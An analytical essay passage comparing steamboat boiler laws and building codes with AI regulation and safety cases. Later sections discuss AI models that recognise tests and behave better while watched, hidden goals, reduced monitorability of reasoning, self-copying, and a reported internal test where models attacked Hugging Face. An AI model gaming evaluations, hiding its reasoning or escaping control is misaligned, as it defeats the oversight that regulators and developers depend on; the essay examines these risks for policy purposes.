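Owners supported some of this. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that western owners wanted the government to pay for inspections and that owners pushed for the licensing of engineers. Licences may have helped owners by preventing any of them from undercutting the others with cheap, unqualified engineers, just as a penalty for skipping tests helps two competing AI developers. Owners also persuaded Congress to drop the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence,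 so the stricter law gave them more protection in court than the weak one had.

The 1852 Act still had gaps. It covered only passenger steamers, exempted ferries and tugs, and didn't forbid racing. Nine supervising inspectors met at least once a year, but nobody was in charge of the whole service. Inspectors wanted a compulsory system of signals because sailing boats without lights kept colliding with steamers, but Scientific American noted that it would need an act of Congress.

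### The Sultana and the Act of 1871

The Sultana exploded near Memphis on 27 April 1865. It had a legal capacity of 376 but was carrying more than 2,400 people, mostly Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. *Boiler Wrecks* puts the death toll at over 1,700. The 1852 Act already banned unsafe boilers and let inspectors limit the number of passengers on long voyages. The Sultana sailed overloaded and with a badly repaired boiler despite these rules, so stricter ones would have made little difference without enforcement.

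Congress passed another safety act in 1866, then reorganised the whole system in 1871 with *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life*. A supervising inspector-general now ran the inspection service. The supervising inspectors could make rules that had the force of law once the Treasury Secretary approved them. Inspections now covered ferries, tugs and freight boats, and captains and chief mates needed licences. An inspector whose fraud or misconduct caused a death was guilty of manslaughter.

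*Boiler Wrecks* concludes from this history that AI laws should contain specific technical rules, that a central body of experts should enforce them, and that they should cover how people use AI as well as how companies build it. It criticises SB 1047 for leaving technical details to an agency and a board, much as the 1838 Act left them to inspectors. That comparison is a little unfair, because the 1871 Act also left many details to a board. The problem in 1838 was that Congress left them to scattered individuals who had no prescribed test or supervisor and faced no penalty for lying.

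Central control didn't end worthless certificates either. In June 1904 the General Slocum burned in New York's East River and about 1,000 people died. A federal inspector had approved its equipment weeks earlier, although many of its life preservers were rotten.

### What the figures show

The historian John Burke argued in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) that an unregulated system had failed and that federal regulation gradually put it right. Langlois and colleagues tested his account with records of explosions on the western rivers and estimates of travel in person-miles, each being one passenger or crew member carried one mile. Their annual figures add up as follows.

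| Years | Person-miles (billions) | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | 3.0 | 63 | 735 | 24.6 |
| 1839–52 | 16.9 | 151 | 1,557 | 9.2 |
| 1853–60 | 20.8 | 47 | 578 | 2.8 |

Deaths per mile fell by about 70% after the 1852 Act. But they had also fallen by more than 60% after the 1838 Act, so a simple before-and-after comparison makes both laws look successful. Congress acted in 1838 because it was a terrible year, with 282 explosion deaths on these rivers, so part of the first fall would probably have happened even without a law.

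Langlois and colleagues used regressions to separate the laws' effects from gradual improvement, allowing for the passage of time, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. The 1852 Act was associated with a drop of about 65% in explosions per mile. The 1838 Act had no significant effect, though they don't print those results. As a check, they pretended that the 1852 Act had arrived in 1848 or 1850, and found no significant effect. They also projected that if the earlier trend had continued, the western rivers would have had about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred.

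This is fairly good evidence that the 1852 Act worked, but engineers were improving the boats at the same time. In the years just before the Act, many owners fitted "doctor pumps", which kept supplying water to the boilers while the boat was docked, and better water gauges became available. Langlois and colleagues think that boilers had been getting safer all along, and suggest that the government's research may have saved more lives than its rules.

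Their own figures only partly support the idea of steady improvement. Explosions per mile fell only slightly from 1839–44 to 1845–52, while deaths per mile rose by about 30%. The law also required gauges and a constant supply of water, so it probably sped up some of the engineering improvements.

The figures stop at 1860, which makes the 1852 Act look better than it would if they continued to 1865. The Act seems to have made explosions much rarer, but the worst one, on the Sultana in 1865, killed about three times as many people as all the western explosions of 1853 to 1860 combined.

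### Boilers on land

Factory boilers could explode too, but the steamboat laws didn't cover them, and insurers were the first to act. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it would have to pay if one exploded. The Senate committee had complained in 1840 that insurance made steamboat owners less careful by reducing what they stood to lose. Hartford's inspections reduced that problem, but only for owners who chose to buy a policy. In the first decade of the twentieth century, the company still counted several hundred boiler explosions a year in the United States, which killed more than 200 people in a typical year.

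On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. The boiler had cracked beneath an overlapping riveted seam, where an inspector could not see the damage. More frequent inspections would not reliably catch such a crack, but manufacturers could build boilers with a different kind of seam. In 1907, after another shoe-factory explosion in the state, Massachusetts created a Board of Boiler Rules with members from boiler manufacturers, boiler users, insurers and operating engineers. Its rules covered design and construction as well as inspection, and Ohio followed in 1911.

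Manufacturers now might face different rules in every state, and a boiler that was legal where they built it might be illegal where they wanted to sell it. Edward Meier, who ran a boiler company and had long campaigned for uniform rules, became president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in 1911. The society appointed a committee that year to write a model code. Its members included boiler manufacturers, a maker of steel plate, an insurer and two engineering professors. The society approved the code, known as the 1914 edition, in early 1915. It had no legal force until a state adopted it, so manufacturers backed a campaign to persuade the states, and more states adopted it over the following years.

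Stigler's theory fits this history quite well, because an industry helped to write its own rules and then lobbied for them. Manufacturers of good boilers could sell one design in many states and no longer had to compete with cheap boilers that used the old seams. The rules also made boilers safer, so the public benefited too. AI companies make a similar argument when they ask for one federal standard in place of many state laws. But the boiler manufacturers wanted every state to adopt a demanding code, while federal preemption can remove state AI laws without replacing them with anything as strict.

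Boiler explosions became much rarer over the following decades, even though engineers used higher steam pressures. The code probably deserves a good part of the credit, but its effect is harder to isolate than that of the 1852 Act because welding also replaced riveting and many factories switched from their own steam engines to electric motors. A better test would compare explosions per boiler in states that adopted the code early with those that adopted it late.

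### Whether the 1838 certificate gave cover

There is little direct evidence of what passengers thought when they saw a certificate on the wall. The growth in travel doesn't show that certificates reassured them. Travel on the western rivers more than tripled between 1838 and 1852, but it had also more than tripled in the seven years before 1838, when boats had no federal certificates. People probably travelled by steamboat because it was fast and cheap.

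The weak law may still have delayed the strong one. According to *Boiler Wrecks*, the Moselle disaster led people to ask whether steamboats were worth having at all. Congress already had the Franklin Institute's standards, and the House was, for once, willing to act. But Congress passed a law with almost no standards in it and took fourteen years to fix it, even though a Senate committee described what was wrong after two. This is what Murray Edelman's theory of symbolic laws would predict. The equivalent danger for AI is that legislators respond to the first serious accident with a disclosure law and then lose interest.

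On the other reading, the weak law helped produce the strong one. Congress had been just as slow when it had no law at all, taking fourteen years to get from the House's first discussion in 1824 to the 1838 Act and another fourteen to get to the 1852 Act. A bill for federally funded inspections failed in 1832, when there was no earlier law to make legislators complacent. After 1838, reformers had a system to criticise and amend. In 1844 a congressman introduced *H. R. 71* to change the Act, and later in the decade *A Bill Supplementary to an act* proposed that two disinterested witnesses attend every inspection. The 1852 Act kept the basic system of licences, inspectors and posted certificates, and added the tests and penalties that had been missing.

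The second reading fits the evidence somewhat better, mainly because the senators who studied the problem in 1840 weren't reassured. But this doesn't prove that the weak law brought the strong one sooner. If Congress had passed nothing after the Moselle, a later disaster might have pushed it straight to a strong law.

Many people died because of the delay in either case. Boiler explosions killed about 1,560 people on the western rivers from 1839 to 1852. If the 1852 rules had applied throughout that period and had cut deaths by 65%, the reduction Langlois and colleagues estimate for explosions, about 1,000 of those people would have survived. The number may be lower because doctor pumps were not yet common. But pressure tests and locked safety valves required no new invention, and the Philadelphia panel had recommended both in 1817.

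## What building codes prevented and where they failed

Building codes offer better evidence about safety rules than steamboat laws do. Two houses on the same street, built under different rules, can face the same fire, so researchers don't have to compare one decade with the next. Investigators have also studied the failures closely, and in some of the worst, people died in buildings that officials had approved.

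### From a model code to a front door

In the United States, the rules for a new house usually start as model codes published by the International Code Council, a private non-profit that revises them every three years. Anyone can propose a change. A committee votes on it, and officials from member governments make the final decision for most codes. A model code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, often with amendments. Florida based its statewide code on the council's model codes from 2000, according to *Results*, a page by the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB).

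Suppose a developer wants to build forty houses on a Californian hillside. The developer sends drawings to the local building department, where a plans examiner can refuse a permit if, for example, the drawings show a roof of untreated wooden shingles. During construction, an inspector checks each part before later work covers it, such as the steel before workers pour concrete and the wiring before they close the walls. An inspector who finds a fault can order the builder to correct it or to stop. The department issues a certificate of occupancy after a final inspection, and nobody may lawfully move in without one.

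Several people can therefore refuse approval before an accident happens. The last refusal costs the developer the most, because by then the developer has paid for forty houses and can't sell them. Banks and insurers also often refuse to lend on or cover a building without the right papers.

Some of the rules are prescriptive and specify how to build. California, for instance, requires a fine wire mesh over vents to keep embers out. Others are performance-based and specify what a building must withstand, such as requiring windows to resist fire for at least 20 minutes. Most codes exempt existing buildings, so a new code protects few people at first. Florida, for example, doesn't make the owners of older homes meet the latest code, as The Journalist's Resource explains in *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*.

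### California's wildfire rules

After a firestorm in the Oakland Hills killed 25 people in 1991, California began requiring fire-resistant roofs on new houses in dangerous areas. To earn the top rating, roofing must go 90 minutes without igniting in a strong wind with a burning brand a foot square on top of it. In 2008 the state added rules for walls, vents, windows and decks.

These rules were compulsory where the state itself fights fires. In cities and other places with their own fire departments, the state recommended hazard zones, which local governments could accept or refuse. The rest of California had no wildfire code, and neither did most of Arizona, Colorado, Oregon and Washington, where information campaigns and incentives encouraged owners to protect their homes.

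Baylis and Boomhower (2021), in *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, used this patchwork to measure the rules' effect. They collected records of 55,408 single-family houses in the path of 112 wildfires between 2003 and 2020. The fires destroyed 39% of them. They compared houses of different ages on the same street in the same fire, then checked whether newer houses were more likely to survive only where a code applied.

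Where the rules were compulsory, houses built before 1998 burned down about as often as houses of the same age in places without a code. Houses built from 1998 to 2007 were 11 percentage points less likely to burn down than the pre-1998 houses, and those built from 2008 onwards were 16 points less likely. In places without a code, newer houses did only slightly better than older ones, and the difference could have been chance. After subtracting that difference, Baylis and Boomhower estimate that the rules made houses about 13 points less likely to burn down where they were compulsory, and about 12 points less likely in the zones where local governments had a choice. The final version of their paper, *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (2026), also reports large improvements from the codes.

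This is strong evidence, because a general improvement in building methods should have helped new houses in Oregon too. In the areas with a code, newer and older houses were also similar in size and stood on similar slopes. If anything, the estimates are too low, since some owners of old houses had replaced their roofs with materials that met the code.

Most cities cooperated even when they could refuse. Of 208 local governments, 151 accepted the state's zones or claimed that their own rules were equally strong. Some rejected the official hazard label because they feared it would lower property values, but still adopted the roof rules. One state fire official said he didn't mind what they called the zone "as long as they adopted the regulations". Residents of these cities got the protection without the label, unlike the public in Murray Edelman's account of laws that provide a symbol and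 little else.

The study also helps explain why voluntary measures fell short. A home was about 2 percentage points more likely to burn down if an older house stood within ten metres, while a nearby house that met the code made no measurable difference. Owners who fireproof their homes therefore also protect neighbours who pay nothing towards the cost, and Baylis and Boomhower estimate that only about a third of owners would take the precautions without a rule.

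Whether the rules are worth their cost depends on how often fires occur. Meeting the 2008 code adds about $15,660 to the price of a house, and losing a house costs about $980,000. The precautions lower the chance of losing the house in a fire by 19.5 percentage points, which saves an average of about $191,000 per fire. If the yearly chance of a fire is 0.45%, the average saving is about $860 a year, roughly enough to repay the cost over 40 years at a 5% discount rate. If the precautions also protect four close neighbours, a yearly chance of 0.27% is enough. Rebuilding the roof and walls of an existing house costs about $62,760 and is worth the money only in a few places where the fire risk is extremely high.

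### Florida after Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes in Florida in 1992 and put 11 insurance companies out of business. People still considered South Florida's local code the strongest protection against hurricanes, but it "essentially failed", according to FLASH's *The Case for Preserving Floridas Building Code System* (2023), a commentary by a disaster-safety non-profit. Subdivisions from the late 1960s had the least damage, and many newer ones did badly. Officials had let the code weaken, evidently over two decades, and had enforced it poorly. The International Code Council's *Florida Building Code Story* attributes $4 billion of the insured losses to bad enforcement in Miami-Dade County.

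Florida replaced its local codes with a statewide one, fully in force from 2001, whose requirements included stronger connections between roofs and walls. *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) tested the code's effect using ten years of insurance data, covering about an eighth of the state's homes and 593,663 claims. The analysis adjusted for wind speed and duration in 18 storms. *Building for disaster* (Czajkowski, Simmons and Done, 2021) reports that homes built to the new code suffered 53% less damage than older ones. Their owners also filed fewer claims, which brings the total reduction to 72%. The published estimate is that each extra dollar spent on building saved about six dollars in losses, although the ratio ranges from just over two to almost eight in different versions of the work.

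The Florida study has a weaker comparison group than the California study. Every new home in Florida had to follow the code, so Simmons and colleagues could only compare new homes with old ones. A five-year-old roof probably holds better than a thirty-year-old one under any code.

A team from Kyoto University and Kobe University dealt with this problem by comparing homes built just before and just after the code took effect. They searched drone and satellite images of eight southern Florida counties after Hurricane Irma in 2017 for the blue tarps that owners put over damaged roofs. Kobe University's *Image analysis of blue-tarped rooftops underscores the effectiveness of stronger building codes* (2026) reports that, among more than a million homes, those built under the new code were about 22% less likely to suffer wind damage, and that when they were damaged, the damage was about 27% less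 severe. Together these figures imply about 43% less damage on average.

That is well below 72%, so some of the earlier estimate probably reflects the age of the houses. But South Florida had already tightened its local code in 1994, so the statewide code may have required fewer changes from builders there than elsewhere. Even the lower figure is a large effect for a rule that added about $4,930 to the cost of a home.

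By contrast, Dehring and Halek's *Do Coastal Building Codes Make Stronger Houses?* found that coastal houses built under federal guidelines suffered more damage than houses built before the guidelines. Baylis and Boomhower describe a related study by the same researchers as small, covering several hundred homes in Hurricane Charley. According to The Journalist's Resource, a 2013 paper on that hurricane linked greater damage to a relaxation of coastal standards. If that explains the first result, the newer houses did worse because the rules had become weaker.

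### The Los Angeles fires of January 2025

In January 2025 the Eaton and Palisades fires burned through dense suburbs of Los Angeles. *What the homes that survived the L.A. fires reveal* (Phillips, Kommenda and colleagues) reports that nine out of ten homes the Eaton Fire destroyed were built before 1970. This is very little evidence that modern codes protected homes, because most homes there were already old. *Socio-ecological impacts of the 2025 Los Angeles urban fires* (Norlen, Sharma and Escobedo, 2026) gives 1946 as the median year of construction in the Eaton area.

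Norlen and colleagues found that in the Eaton area, neighbourhoods with more homes built after 2008 lost a clearly smaller share of their homes. In the Palisades, such neighbourhoods lost a slightly larger share, though that result was barely distinguishable from chance. Palisades neighbourhoods whose typical home was newer did better.

In the Palisades Fire, the density of surrounding buildings mattered much more to a home's survival than the home's age. Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), in *Explainable GeoAI for urban wildfire structure loss*, analysed 9,883 residential buildings, of which 5,566 burned down. A typical increase in the number of buildings within 100 metres quadrupled the odds of destruction, while a typical step towards newer construction cut them by only 15%. Farajpoor and Narimani warn against reading the 15% as the effect of the building code, since newer houses also stand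 in neighbourhoods with different layouts.

The materials that codes require seemed to help. IBHS (2025), a research institute for the property insurance industry, found that homes with four protective features, including a top-rated roof and double-pane windows, had a 54% chance of avoiding damage, compared with 36% for homes with only one. Firefighting complicates any such comparison. UC ANR Fire Network (2026) reports that firefighters' work was key to saving most of the homes that survived the Eaton Fire.

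California had also been slow to finish its own rules. In 2020 legislators required owners in the most dangerous areas to clear flammable material within five feet of a house. When the fires came more than four years later, officials still hadn't written the regulations to put this into effect.

### Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of council flats in west London. During a refurbishment, contractors covered it in insulation and aluminium panels that had a plastic core. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the panels and up the outside of the building, and 72 people died. The public inquiry published its final report in September 2024 and blamed decades of government failure and dishonesty by companies (summarised in Cedrec's *Grenfell report exposes failures and corporate dishonesty*, 2024).

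English law already required the outside of a building to "adequately resist the spread of fire", and the cladding did not comply. But a performance-based rule like this leaves builders and inspectors to decide what is adequate, so they depend on test results and official guidance.

According to ARCH's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report published*, Arconic, which made the panels, withheld poor results from fire tests it had commissioned from the British Board of Agrément, a private company that certifies building products. The board then made statements about the product that Arconic knew were false. Celotex, one of the insulation manufacturers, also made false claims about its product.

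The certifiers depended on manufacturers as customers, which gave them a reason not to scrutinise products too closely. The Building Research Establishment, formerly the government's testing laboratory, had been in this position since the government privatised it in 1997. The International Bar Association's *Grenfell report* says the inquiry criticised both certifiers for putting commercial interests ahead of independence and rigour. Karpf worries about the same dependence when AI evaluators work inside the companies they judge.

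A fire at Lakanal House in south London killed six people in 2009, and four years later a coroner asked the government to make its fire guidance clearer. The government had not finished revising the guidance when Grenfell Tower burned. The inquiry found that a "deregulatory agenda" dominated the responsible department so thoroughly that even matters of life and death were "ignored, delayed or disregarded", The Independent reported. The inquiry also considered the guidance inadequate and called for a single construction regulator and an urgent review of the guidance, according to CMS's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report*.

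The council's inspectors could still have refused to approve the work, but they issued a completion certificate in July 2016, eleven months before the fire. Every check that might have stopped the cladding was formally in place, but the people responsible relied on one another's documents, and the first of those documents contained dishonest claims.

### Turkey's amnesties

Turkey tightened its building rules after an earthquake near İzmit killed more than 17,000 people in 1999. By 2018 it had a modern earthquake code and a national system of inspection by private firms. But its governments repeatedly legalised buildings that broke the rules, and in 2018, shortly before an election, parliament passed an especially broad amnesty.

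Under Turkey's building amnesty, an owner whose building had no permit, or didn't match its permit, could describe it on a form, pay a fee and receive a registration certificate. The certificate cancelled demolition orders and unpaid fines and let the owner connect water and electricity. No engineer had to check whether the building could survive an earthquake, because the law made that the owner's responsibility. At a rally in Kahramanmaraş in 2019, President Erdoğan said the amnesty had solved the problems of 144,156 people there.

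On 6 February 2023, two earthquakes devastated Kahramanmaraş and a large area around it, killing more than 50,000 people in Turkey. The BBC soon reported an estimate by Pelin Pınar Giritlioğlu, of the Istanbul branch of the city planners' chamber, that up to 75,000 buildings in the affected region had received amnesties. The estimate doesn't show how many of those buildings collapsed, or whether they did so more often than others nearby.

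Buildings with ordinary permits collapsed too, including Rönesans Rezidans, a large block of luxury flats in Antakya that was only about ten years old. Until 2019 builders could in practice choose the private firm that inspected their work, much as British manufacturers could choose who tested their products. The amnesty was therefore not solely to blame, but it is an unusually pure example of a rule that legitimises without constraining. It even removed existing constraints, since some of the buildings it covered had been under demolition orders.

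### The home builders' seats

An industry can also weaken a code before any government adopts it. In October 2019 The New York Times reported that the International Code Council and the National Association of Home Builders had an undisclosed written agreement. It guaranteed the home builders four of the eleven voting seats on two committees that decide on changes to the model codes for houses.

The builders' four votes were not a majority on a committee of eleven, but their opponents needed six of the other seven votes to win. A change that a committee had rejected could then pass only with a two-thirds majority of the voting officials. The builders used their position to resist stricter energy rules. The 2009 and 2012 codes had brought large energy savings, but the US Department of Energy put the further savings at less than 1% for the 2015 edition and less than 2% for the 2018 edition.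 The agreement may have contributed to this slowdown, but the earlier editions had also already made many of the cheaper improvements.

Soon after the report appeared, many city and state officials voted on the next edition of the energy code and approved changes that would save about 9%. In 2021 the council, with the home builders' support, took away the officials' final vote on the code and gave the decision to committees.

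This agreement is closer to proof of capture than anything in the record of SB 1047, because a document shows what the industry asked for and got. It does not fit the idea that large companies use strict rules to shut out small rivals, because the builders wanted rules that were cheaper for all builders to follow. Other people would pay for this through higher energy bills. The agreement also concerned energy more than collapse or fire, so it doesn't undermine the evidence from California and Florida.

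### What the certificates were worth

Building codes helped make houses that banks would lend on, insurers would cover and strangers would buy. *Wildfire risk and home prices* (2026) finds that Californian buyers pay more for homes covered by the wildfire code, and that the premium roughly equals the cost of basic fire protection. In the Florida study, damaged homes sold unrepaired went for about 13% less than undamaged ones, so a code that prevents damage also protects the owner's investment.

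Defenders of ordinary regulation can say that people were mostly right to trust these houses, because the houses were safer. They can also point out that when trust failed after Grenfell, many British lenders refused mortgages on flats until a specialist had examined the outside walls, and owners who couldn't get an examination often couldn't sell. Parliament then created a regulator that must approve tall residential buildings in England before developers start work and again before anyone moves in. On this reading, Grenfell and Turkey are arguments for inspectors who don't depend on the people they inspect.

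Proponents of the fig-leaf argument would point out that the same certificates were worth just as much to a seller when the inspection behind them was inadequate. A tenant in Grenfell Tower could not test the panels, and a family renting a flat in Kahramanmaraş could not see how much steel was in the columns. A residents' group at Grenfell was sceptical and wrote in November 2016 that only a catastrophe would expose their landlord's neglect of safety, but it couldn't make anyone act.

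The fig-leaf reading also applies to codes that work. California's rules made it more acceptable to build on fire-prone hillsides. If a code cuts each house's chance of destruction by 40% but developers build two-thirds more houses in the fire zone, the expected number of houses destroyed stays the same. In the Camp Fire of 2018, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise, homes built after 1997 survived more often than older ones, but most of them still burned. The survival rates were nearly 40% and 11%, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Landmark study shows rebuilding Los Angeles to wildfire safety standards* (2026).

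The defenders' best answer is that a state can have building codes and also laws that decide whether anyone may build on a site at all, such as zoning and environmental law. Guenoc Valley, a planned resort in Lake County, California, was to have more than a thousand homes, all of which would have had to meet the state's fire code. In January 2022 a judge still overturned the county's approval of the resort, because the county hadn't properly examined how people would escape a wildfire.

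## Whether safe AI can be specified the way a safe building can

A building code works when someone can state what a structure must withstand and an inspector can check that it does. California's roofing rule, for example, specifies the size of a burning brand and how many minutes a roof must withstand it, and a laboratory can test a piece of roof to see whether it passes. If nobody can write a comparable rule for a frontier model, the good record of building codes is a poor guide to what an AI code would achieve.

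### What engineers know about buildings

Engineers know the loads a building has to bear. American designers usually allow for 50 pounds per square foot of office floor and take wind speeds from maps based on decades of weather records. Nobody has comparable figures for a general-purpose model. Millions of people give it tasks that its developers never thought of, and some look for wording that gets past its safeguards.

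Howell's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (American Enterprise Institute, 2024) argues that regulators write AI rules as if the consequences were known and the risks could be quantified, and so tend to guard against the dangers of older technologies. Her example is the law that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor car, as if the car were a horse that might bolt. She thinks the flag also gave bystanders a false sense of security, but offers no evidence for this.

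Regulators could avoid part of this problem by writing separate rules for each use. The Spectator's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) points out that there is no single code for electricity. Building codes cover the wiring in a house, and product safety rules cover toasters. But such rules, like IBM's 2023 proposal, would miss harm that a model does before its release, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

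Builders also work with tested materials. A steel mill can pull a sample until it breaks, and a beam from the same batch will be about as strong. Developers make an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, and nobody can predict from those numbers everything the model will do. More training changes the numbers, so a test of one version is weak evidence about the next.

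A safety margin is harder to define for AI too. The 1852 steamboat inspectors could test boilers at one and a half times their working pressure because the stress on the metal rises in proportion to the pressure. Testers can attack a model harder than ordinary users would, but a more capable model may do things that a weaker one never did. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says this "emergent complexity" makes it difficult to make safety arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

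Finally, most building failures are local, and engineers can learn from them. NIST, the US standards agency, has investigated such failures for more than 50 years and helps turn the lessons into building codes. When suspended walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people, investigators traced the collapse to a change in that hotel's design. By contrast, every copy of an AI model has the same flaws. Its developer can withdraw all the copies at once, as regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, but only if nobody has stolen or published the model and it hasn't copied itself elsewhere.

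### How aviation put a number on software

Software is a closer comparison than steel. In the lecture *Regulatory Tales*, the computer security researcher Carl Landwehr (2021) describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set a standard for software when manufacturers began to let computers control aircraft in the 1970s. The FAA first suggested that the software should never cause an accident, just as wings should never fall off. Developers thought they couldn't certify that and asked for a number. The FAA eventually required no more than one failure per billion hours of flight, or one in 100 million ten-hour flights.

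Testing alone cannot demonstrate such a low rate. If failures happen at random at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, a tester needs that chance to fall to 5%, which takes about 3/*r* hours without a failure. For the FAA's target, that is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

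The FAA therefore relies on analysis as well. Developers have to document which parts of the program implement each requirement for the aircraft, down to the code the computer runs. An AI company can document its training software this way, but it can't trace a requirement such as "never deceive the user" to particular numbers inside the model.

The same formula gives more encouraging results for everyday errors. To show that a chatbot defames someone in fewer than one in a million conversations, a developer needs about three million test conversations with no cases. If the chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in a million would still mean 100 cases a day, so a regulator might demand a lower rate. But the regulator could set a limit and check whether the chatbot meets it, provided that the test conversations resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way in both.

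### When a product recognises the test

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the conditions of the official emissions test and ran the engine cleanly, then let it pollute on the road. The scheme worked for years, until a researcher from West Virginia University measured exhaust from cars on the road in 2014. Landwehr concludes that observing a product in the real world is the "acid test".

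Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests on purpose, but an AI model that can recognise a test might behave better during it even if nobody intended this. A regulator who fears an irreversible catastrophe also can't wait to see what the model does in the real world.

Developers try to get round this by monitoring how a model reasons as well as what it does. According to Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI introduced monitoring of everything done by Astra, its new model of autumn 2026, including its written reasoning, and required it to pass an alignment test before most employees could use it. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called Astra's "lack of monitorability" alarming. If he is right, one of the main ways of checking a model's intentions became less reliable as the models became more dangerous.

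Many people who build these systems share the concern. *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 employees of frontier companies have now signed, warns that capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". This warning makes it hard for those companies to argue that they have a reliable inspection method and only need a law to require it. The signatories describe a real risk, but their statement doesn't show that control has already failed.

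### Why Yudkowsky and Soares think no code would be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the most sweeping case against the comparison with buildings in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow an AI more than they build it. Training rewards good behaviour, but many different goals could produce that behaviour during training. Natural selection, for example, favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. A model could likewise finish training with goals that produce the behaviour its makers want in familiar situations but not in new ones.

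Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to overpower them, but need to know how it will act once it is strong enough. If it acts badly then, in their view, developers won't get a second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers mostly can't repair a probe after it leaves the ground, and even experienced space agencies still lose them.

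Building codes developed under much more forgiving conditions, because people who ignored the lesson of one disaster could still learn it from a later one. London required brick or stone walls after the fire of 1666. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, engineers concluded that well-braced wooden buildings fixed firmly to their foundations could have survived, but the city didn't add earthquake resistance to its code. According to Landwehr, California's first such requirement came after another earthquake, in Santa Barbara in 1925.

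The contraception example shows that training can miss its target, but not that it will miss by enough to kill everyone. Developers can also examine and retrain a model many times. If AI improves in small steps, what they learn from one model may still apply to the next, and the trial that matters will differ less from earlier ones. But to defeat the comparison with buildings, Yudkowsky and Soares only have to show that no inspector can tell a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one, not that catastrophe is certain.

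That narrower claim has support outside MIRI. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) says that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, "even in theory". He expects auditors to fall back on unprincipled judgements while companies press them to approve the next model. As in the fig-leaf argument, the companies would then continue dangerously, but "with a stamp of approval".

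### Russell's burden of proof

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, argues that companies should not be allowed to release an AI system until they have shown with high confidence that it will not cross certain red lines, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or helping terrorists build biological weapons. He told the Senate in July 2023 that the difficulty of preventing such behaviour was no excuse.

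This rule is attractive because legislators don't have to know how to make AI safe. They only have to decide what it must never do, and the developer has to find a design that complies. Aircraft manufacturers and drug companies already have to prove safety this way.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as proof. A regulator that accepts good test results could approve an unsafe model that detects when it is being tested. If the regulator instead demands the kind of analysis that the FAA requires for flight software, today's large models would probably all fail, including those that millions of people use without coming to harm. Russell accepts that some systems could not be built under such a rule. He thinks developers should move to designs that allow proof. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore let people correct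 them or switch them off. The leading companies haven't rebuilt their models on that principle, so his rule could in effect halt development for years.

Amodei thinks that careful developers can make the risks "very small" without going that far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this and hardly argues for it, but accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. They disagree about whether the same methods will work on much more capable systems, and more years of safe chatbots wouldn't settle that.

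### Rules without a complete theory

Defenders of regulation can reply that engineers did not fully understand boilers either. In the 1830s some people still thought boilers exploded because water touching overheated iron produced hydrogen. Congress could require a pressure test in 1852 without a complete theory of explosions, because a boiler that split when filled with cold water under pressure was unfit for steam.

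The boiler example supports rules that catch known defects. It is less useful for answering the worry that an AI system might have hidden goals, because a boiler can't deliberately pass an inspection and fail later.

Performance-based codes are another way to regulate something nobody fully understands. Nobody today could write a prescriptive code for AI, because it would have to specify how to train a safe model. A performance-based code would specify what the model must not do and leave the method to the developer. The developer could then present its evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using safety cases to check whether companies comply with future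 rules.

A safety case starts with a claim, such as that a model will not cause a serious cyberattack, and breaks it down into smaller claims that evidence can support. The developer might argue that the model isn't skilled enough to carry out the attack, and cite its failures in realistic tests as evidence. If the model is skilled enough, the developer might argue that monitoring and isolation would stop it. If those could fail, the developer would have to argue that the model wouldn't attempt the attack. The first argument stops working as models improve, and the second becomes harder to make because more skilled models are harder to contain. Westover thinks nobody can support the third argument.

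OpenAI has moved towards using safety cases. In September 2026 it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

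This improves on testing a model shortly before its release, because a model can do harm while its developer is still training it, whereas a half-finished house mostly endangers the people working on it. But OpenAI says it can't yet match the rigour of aviation, which is a reason to treat its safety cases as early attempts.

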